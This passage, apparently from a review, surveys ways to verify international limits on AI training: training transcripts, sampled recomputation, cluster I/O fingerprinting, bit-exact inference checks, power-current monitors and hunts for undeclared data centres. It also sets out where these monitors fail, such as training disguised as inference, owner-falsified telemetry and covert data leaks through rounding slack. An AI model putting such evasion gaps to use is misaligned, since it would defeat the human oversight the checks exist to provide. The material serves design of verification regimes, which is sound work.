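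An inspector who later reads a hash from the chip asks the owner for a training transcript that leads to the hashed weights. To test the transcript, the verifier takes two neighbouring checkpoints, repeats the training between them and checks whether the result is close to the later one. A different training run would almost never produce the same millions of weights, so a genuine transcript shows how large the run was and what data went into it.

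Shavit assumed that a state could tamper with the firmware of chips in its possession, but that tampering would usually leave physical damage. Inspectors would therefore pick chips at random, check their serial numbers and look for signs of tampering. A large run uses many chips, so even a small sample is likely to include one of them. The table shows how many chips inspectors would have to check each year for a 90% chance of catching a run within a month of its end, if all the chips are NVIDIA H100s.

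| Operations in the training run | Inspections if the owner has 100,000 chips | If it has 10 million |
|---|---|---|
| 3 × 10^23 (GPT-3) | 24,300 | 2.4 million |
| 10^25 | 771 | 77,200 |
| 1.3 × 10^26 | 60 | 6,020 |

Shavit estimated that about 232 inspectors could monitor 10 million chips worldwide for runs of 10^25 operations, assuming faster chips, which would need more inspections. For comparison, the International Atomic Energy Agency had 280 inspectors in 2021.

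Nobody knew how to make a transcript impossible to fake, and researchers had already fooled earlier versions of the rerunning test. Shavit suggested making owners commit to their data and settings before training starts, so that they couldn't invent a training history to fit the final weights. The scheme would also need security features that many chips in use at the time lacked. It would have to exempt some chips until inspectors could reliably tell training from other work, such as climate modelling.

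### Recomputing a random sample

Rerunning everything would take as much computing power as the owner used, so the verifier checks a sample. Suppose a log has 10,000 segments, 100 of them are false, and the verifier recomputes 300 chosen at random. Each recomputed segment has a 99% chance of being genuine, so the verifier has about a 5% chance (0.99^300) of missing every false segment and a 95% chance of catching at least one.

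The result depends on the share of the log that is false and hardly at all on the log's length. With 10 million segments, 300 checks would still have a 95% chance of exposing an owner who falsified 1% of them. Rarer cheating is much harder to find:

| False segments out of 10,000 | Chance that 300 checks find one | Checks needed for a 95% chance |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 95% | 300 |
| 10 | 26% | 2,600 |
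| 1 | 3% | 9,500 |

Very rare cheating may not matter when enforcing a cap on training. A data centre with 100,000 H100s running at 40% of their top speed performs roughly 1.3 × 10^27 operations a year. A training run of 10^26 operations, the threshold in the Californian and New York laws, would be about 8% of that, and fewer than 40 checks would have a 95% chance of finding it. But some dangerous jobs need little computing, such as retraining a finished model to remove its safeguards, and a small number of checks would probably miss them.

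As with sampled proofs, the owner has to commit to the log before the verifier chooses which segments to check, and the verifier has to recognise every false segment it recomputes. Sampling also can't find work that the owner never logged. If the log leaves out a whole training run, the verifier could recompute all 10,000 segments without finding anything wrong. The verifier needs separate evidence of how much computation the chips did, which it can compare with the total in the log.

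### Six layers of evidence

Baker and colleagues propose six layers of verification, each of which could in principle detect violations by itself. They list every layer's weaknesses, which makes it possible to work out where another layer would help:

| Layer | How it might fail | What could still catch the violation |
|---|---|---|
| Security features in the chips | A supplier or the owner has tampered with them | Taps and sensors that both sides have vetted |
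| Network taps, which record data passing between chips | Undeclared work sends little data through the tapped cables | Power meters, because the work still uses electricity |
| Power meters and other sensors, combined with recomputation | Different amounts of work can use the same energy | Taps, because training on many chips creates heavy traffic |
| Whistleblowers | Few people know, or they all stay loyal | The technical layers |
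| Interviews with staff | People lie convincingly | Logs that contradict them |
| National intelligence | The owner's security keeps spies out | Whistleblowers |

Layers are most useful when they fail independently. If three layers each had an independent 70% chance of catching a violation, at least one would catch it about 97% of the time. But the taps and the sensors may rely on the same trusted cluster, a small group of computers that both sides guard and use to analyse the evidence. If one side secretly controlled that cluster, it could defeat both layers at once.

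Baker and colleagues expect that determined states will be able to get around the technical layers until research makes substantial progress. Whistleblower programmes and interviews could start with little preparation.

### What could start soon

*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) argues that physical access can often replace technology that doesn't exist yet. Inspectors could immediately start visiting data centres, counting chips and installing cameras. Chips could instead prove their location by answering signals from servers around the world, but this would require new chips or an added processor, with better protection for the secret key that each chip uses to identify itself.

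Scher and Thiergart were also optimistic about limiting the connections between groups of chips. A group of 128 chips, for example, could have fast internal links but an outside connection with only enough capacity for text. It could then answer customers' questions but couldn't usefully join a large training run, which needs to exchange far more data. Inspectors could enforce this with minor changes to existing equipment and without seeing any code.

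Checking declared work by recomputing it requires a data centre that both sides trust, which Scher and Thiergart called "a tall order". They thought engineers could design and test one version of the flexHEG guarantee processor in less than two years and then add it to existing chips. Two years have passed since that estimate. In April 2026 Ansari rated 20 hardware mechanisms and found that the ones treaties would need most were the least mature.

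Ansari also noted that software could recognise AI training with 95% accuracy in cooperative data centres, but that nobody had systematically tested it against owners who were trying to hide their work. Several groups ran such tests later in the year.

### Fingerprinting everything that enters and leaves

If a verifier records a hash of all the data that crosses a data centre's boundary, the owner can't later alter its records of that data without being detected. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues, 2026) presents a design for a gateway that does this at sites with 100,000 chips or more. The gateway sits on every cable that connects the site to the outside. The verifier receives only the hashes, and the owner has to store the original data.

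Later, the verifier picks some hashes at random. The owner takes the matching data to a secure facility, which repeats the declared work and checks that it produces the same output. If the owner misreported 0.1% of its records, 3,200 checks would have a 96% chance of finding at least one.

The gateway also removes most opportunities to hide messages in the traffic. It overwrites parts of each data packet that the sender could otherwise choose freely, and it releases packets on a fixed schedule so that their timing carries little information. The largest remaining gap is in the model's answers, because recomputation usually has to tolerate small rounding differences. Cankaya and colleagues estimate that in the worst case, where the owner manipulates every answer, a site with 200,000 busy chips could leak up to 40 megabits a second this way, enough to carry a terabyte in under three days.

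Nobody has built the gateway yet. A simulation of part of it handled about 39 megabits a second. A typical cable at the edge of a data centre carries 100 gigabits a second, about 2,500 times as much. Other researchers have built equipment that rewrites packets at full speed, and Cankaya and colleagues think a small team could build a demonstration in a few months.

Even a perfect gateway wouldn't directly reveal a secret training run inside the data centre. The gateway would make the finished model hard to get out, but the owner could still use the model on site. To detect the run, inspectors need to tap the cables between chips or measure the chips' activity.

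### Repeating a calculation to the last bit

The gap in the model's answers would close if the verifier could reproduce every answer exactly. This is difficult because rounding depends on the order in which a chip adds numbers. *Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs* (Cankaya, 2026) found that this order is rarely random, because the hardware and software determine it. With the same model of chip, the same software and the same number of requests in each batch, repeated runs gave identical results, except for a few compressed models whose software added numbers in whatever order they arrived.

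Cankaya then wrote a program that runs on ordinary processors and imitates how NVIDIA chips round numbers. He tested it on Qwen3-4B, a small open model, against the A100, L40, L40S and H100, which span three generations of chip design. The program predicted every bit of the main parts of the calculation correctly. In one test, it matched all 71 million intermediate numbers for a text of 4,000 tokens.

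The owner has to record the type of chip, the exact weights, the software versions, how it split the model between chips, and the size of each batch. The batch size changes as requests arrive, but recording it adds only one number per step.

Rounding then becomes useful evidence. If the owner reports the wrong chip or software, or secretly processes extra requests in the same batch, the last digits of the results will often reveal it. Some neighbouring batch sizes produce identical results, so this check won't expose every extra request.

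Cankaya estimates the computing power needed to check 3,200 requests a day, each of 6,000 tokens, for a model that uses 100 billion weights per token. The arithmetic alone would take about three server processors. Imitating the rounding would take at least ten times as many, but thirty or so processors would be a trivial expense for a government.

The method hasn't been tried on training, which uses additional operations that can add numbers in an unpredictable order. Predictable versions of these operations exist, and DeepSeek reports using them for its own models, so exact checks of Shavit's training segments may be possible. The program also doesn't yet cover chips from other makers or mixture-of-experts models, which use only some of their weights for each token and include most frontier models.

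### Recognising work from a chip's electric current

Training draws power in a different pattern from answering questions (inference), partly because the chip repeatedly pauses its heaviest calculations to update the weights. In *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, Gargiulo and Kulp (2026) clamped a probe around the power cables of one NVIDIA H200. They made 930 five-second recordings, covering 17 open language models and 25 other workloads. Their software distinguished training, inference and non-AI work with 97% accuracy on models it hadn't been trained on.

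*Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry* (Rahman and Tajdari, 2026) reached about 98% using nine measurements that NVIDIA chips already report, such as temperature and memory use. Collecting these measurements adds almost no overhead, but they pass through software that the owner controls, so the owner could falsify them. The verifier's own probe avoids this problem, but someone has to install and guard it.

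Gargiulo and Kulp also made 680 recordings of training disguised as inference in four ways. They tested their software on each disguise after training it only on the other three. It caught three of the disguises at least 99% of the time, but the hardest one only 48–88% of the time. An extra rule raised that rate to at least 98%. The disguises slowed training by 28–69%, so they would be expensive for a cheating owner. Someone who spent longer on the problem might find better disguises.

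Kimpson (2026), in *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, trained a monitor only on declared work and had it flag anything else, so he did not need to predict how forbidden work might be disguised. In 23.4 hours of recordings from one H200, the monitor flagged at least 99.9% of the five-second windows that contained forbidden training. It also caught all 188 episodes of training hidden among declared work, typically within three seconds. It raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours.

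An alarm shows only that the chip did something undeclared. When the chip ran ordinary non-AI programs that weren't in the declaration, the monitor was in alarm 99.8% of the time. The owner might have an innocent explanation, so an alarm justifies an investigation but doesn't prove a violation.

The monitor's accuracy also depends on its recordings of the declared work. When Kimpson left out recordings of the idle chip, the monitor raised an alarm almost constantly while the chip was idle, so an inspector would notice the mistake. Training during the recordings is a more serious danger, because the monitor may then accept later training without raising an alarm. Inspectors therefore have to supervise the recordings and regularly test the monitor with work that should trigger an alarm. They also need to record on several days. When Kimpson used recordings made in about four minutes, the monitor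 wrongly flagged 29% of the same kind of work on other days.

### How much work a power meter can miss

A verifier could try to detect unlogged work by comparing a data centre's electricity use with its log, but the energy a chip uses per operation varies. In the simplest model, a chip's energy use is the number of operations multiplied by the energy per operation, plus overhead such as cooling. In *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?*, Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026) measured between 1.10 and 2.19 picojoules (trillionths of a joule) per operation on an NVIDIA A100 for a common 16-bit format, depending mainly on the numbers being multiplied.

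A declared job of 10^17 operations could therefore use anywhere from 110 to 219 kilojoules, even without overhead. If the meter reads 219, the verifier can't tell whether the declared job used all of that energy, or used only 110 kilojoules and left 109 for other work.

Kimpson and colleagues calculated the largest amount of hidden work that a meter can't rule out. A value of 1 equals all the work the chip could do in the same time in the declared format.

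| What the verifier knows besides the meter reading | Hidden work it can't rule out |
|---|---|
| The number format of the declared work | 1.16 |
| Also how much energy the declared work needs, from rerunning it | 0.34 |
| Also that hidden work would resemble the language-model calculations in the tests | 0.071 |
| Also that the chip stayed in use throughout | 0.059 |

The highest value exceeds 1 because hidden work could use a faster format. The values are upper limits that assume the worst about several things at once. In an actual test, the researchers hid 0.41 of a machine's work from the meter.

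Rerunning the work improves the limit only if inspectors know the chip's clock speed, which they can't yet measure in a way the owner couldn't falsify. Without it, the limit stays at about 1, so a meter adds little. An antenna beside the rack might pick up the clock speed, but Kimpson and colleagues left that for future work.

### Keeping the inspectors' equipment from leaking

Rivals resist inspection because they fear spying, so the data centre's owner must be able to see what the verifier's equipment sends out. In the gateway design, hashes leave on a separate optical fibre. A passive splitter, a piece of glass with no processor in it, sends the owner a copy of the light. The owner can recompute the hashes and confirm that the verifier received nothing else. The owner also controls a device that evens out the timing of the hashes, in case the verifier's equipment encodes secrets in small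 delays.

The gateway overwrites parts of the packets with random numbers, and anyone who chose these numbers alone could use them to send a message. Each side therefore commits to a number before seeing the other's, and the gateway combines the two. Neither side has to trust a processor that the other made.

Recomputation requires the weights and data, so it happens in the trusted cluster, which has no outside connection. In Shavit's version, the owner first gives the verifier only hashes of the transcript. The owner later loads the transcript itself into the cluster. The cluster confirms that the hashes match, reruns the chosen segments and tests whether the run obeyed the rules. The verifier learns the results without seeing the weights or the training data.

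A current probe could be used to spy, because researchers have used similar measurements to recover the architecture and weights of neural networks. Gargiulo and Kulp sampled the current 10 million times a second, but their software worked almost as well with 1/256 as many samples. An agreement could therefore require probes to sample more slowly, which should reveal less, and to send their recordings straight to the trusted cluster. Separate tests are needed to measure how much a slower probe would still reveal.

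### From one chip to a whole data centre

Both studies of supply current used a single H200, and Kimpson's used a model with only 168 million weights. Kimi K3 has more than 10,000 times as many. The limits on hidden work come from A100s measured one at a time, and Kimpson and colleagues don't know how to extend them to many chips that share power and cooling. Even if the best limit, 0.059, did apply to a site with 100,000 A100s, about 6 × 10^25 operations a year could still be hidden, enough for a large training run.

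At one false alarm per chip every 8.8 hours, 100,000 monitored chips would produce about 11,000 false alarms an hour. Inspectors could ignore alarms unless many chips raised them together, since a large training run would affect thousands of chips at once. They could also monitor only a random sample of chips, if every chip had an identical casing so that the owner couldn't tell which ones contained a probe.

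Another approach is to measure the whole building's power consumption. Kimpson, Baker and Graham's *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (2026) looks for the regular pattern that training produces in this total while smaller jobs are also running. The method detected training hidden among workloads declared as inference, but only in simulated data.

### Data centres that nobody declared

None of these checks can detect training at a site that inspectors don't know about.

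According to *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026), satellites reliably find data centres that use more than about 10 megawatts, enough for roughly 10,000 H100s. Smaller ones look much like ordinary buildings. The paper argues that as dangerous models need less computing power, finding hidden sites will become infeasible sooner than tracking new chips or monitoring known sites will.

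Scher and Thiergart would concentrate on tracking chips instead of searching for buildings. Because there are so few manufacturers, inspectors could count the chips as they leave the factory and record each owner in a directory, as Shavit proposed. Chips already sold are harder to track. Koopmanschap and Barten report that Epoch AI traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to the companies that own them, but identified the buildings for only 15% of the total. Epoch AI looked only for large sites and used public sources, so governments could probably do better.

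The inventory would have to be very accurate. Parshall (2026), in *Detection of dark compute via grid-side power monitoring*, calculates that about 20,000 H100s could perform 10^27 operations in two years. Those H100s would be about a thousandth of 20.2 million chips.

Parshall suggests using the electricity grid to find the remaining sites. The smallest site he considers has 16 H100s, because newer training methods might let hundreds of small sites work on one model. Such a site would use about 26 kilowatts around the clock, as much as 20 American homes, while most businesses use much less at night. In one sample of 796 larger buildings, only six had demand as steady as an AI site's, so inspectors could visit the few buildings with unusually steady demand.

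Electricity companies have found hidden loads of this size before. In the early 2010s, illegal cannabis growers in British Columbia were stealing about 850 gigawatt-hours a year. Parshall estimates that this theft was spread across about 4,000 sites, each using 20–40 kilowatts. The local utility compared measurements from about 9,000 points on its network and cut the theft by more than 80%.

The grid data wouldn't directly expose a small AI site that shared a meter with a much larger electricity user, so inspectors would have to visit a sample of the sites that could be hiding one. In many of Parshall's scenarios, this would take around 30,000 visits a year in the United States, similar to the number of workplace safety inspections there. But only about fifty American industrial sites use enough power to conceal an AI site with 20,000 H100s. Parshall doesn't consider sites that generate their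 own electricity off the grid. A foreign verifier would also need the host country to share honest grid data.

Human sources can reveal a secret project without meters or chip records. If 200 people knew about the project and each had an independent 1% chance of reporting it in a given year, the chance of at least one report would be 87%. With 20 people, it would be 18%. The 1% is invented, and the chances may not be independent, since colleagues may all be loyal or all be afraid, but large projects are harder to keep secret. Human sources will become less useful if AI systems take over more of the work and fewer people need to know about the project.
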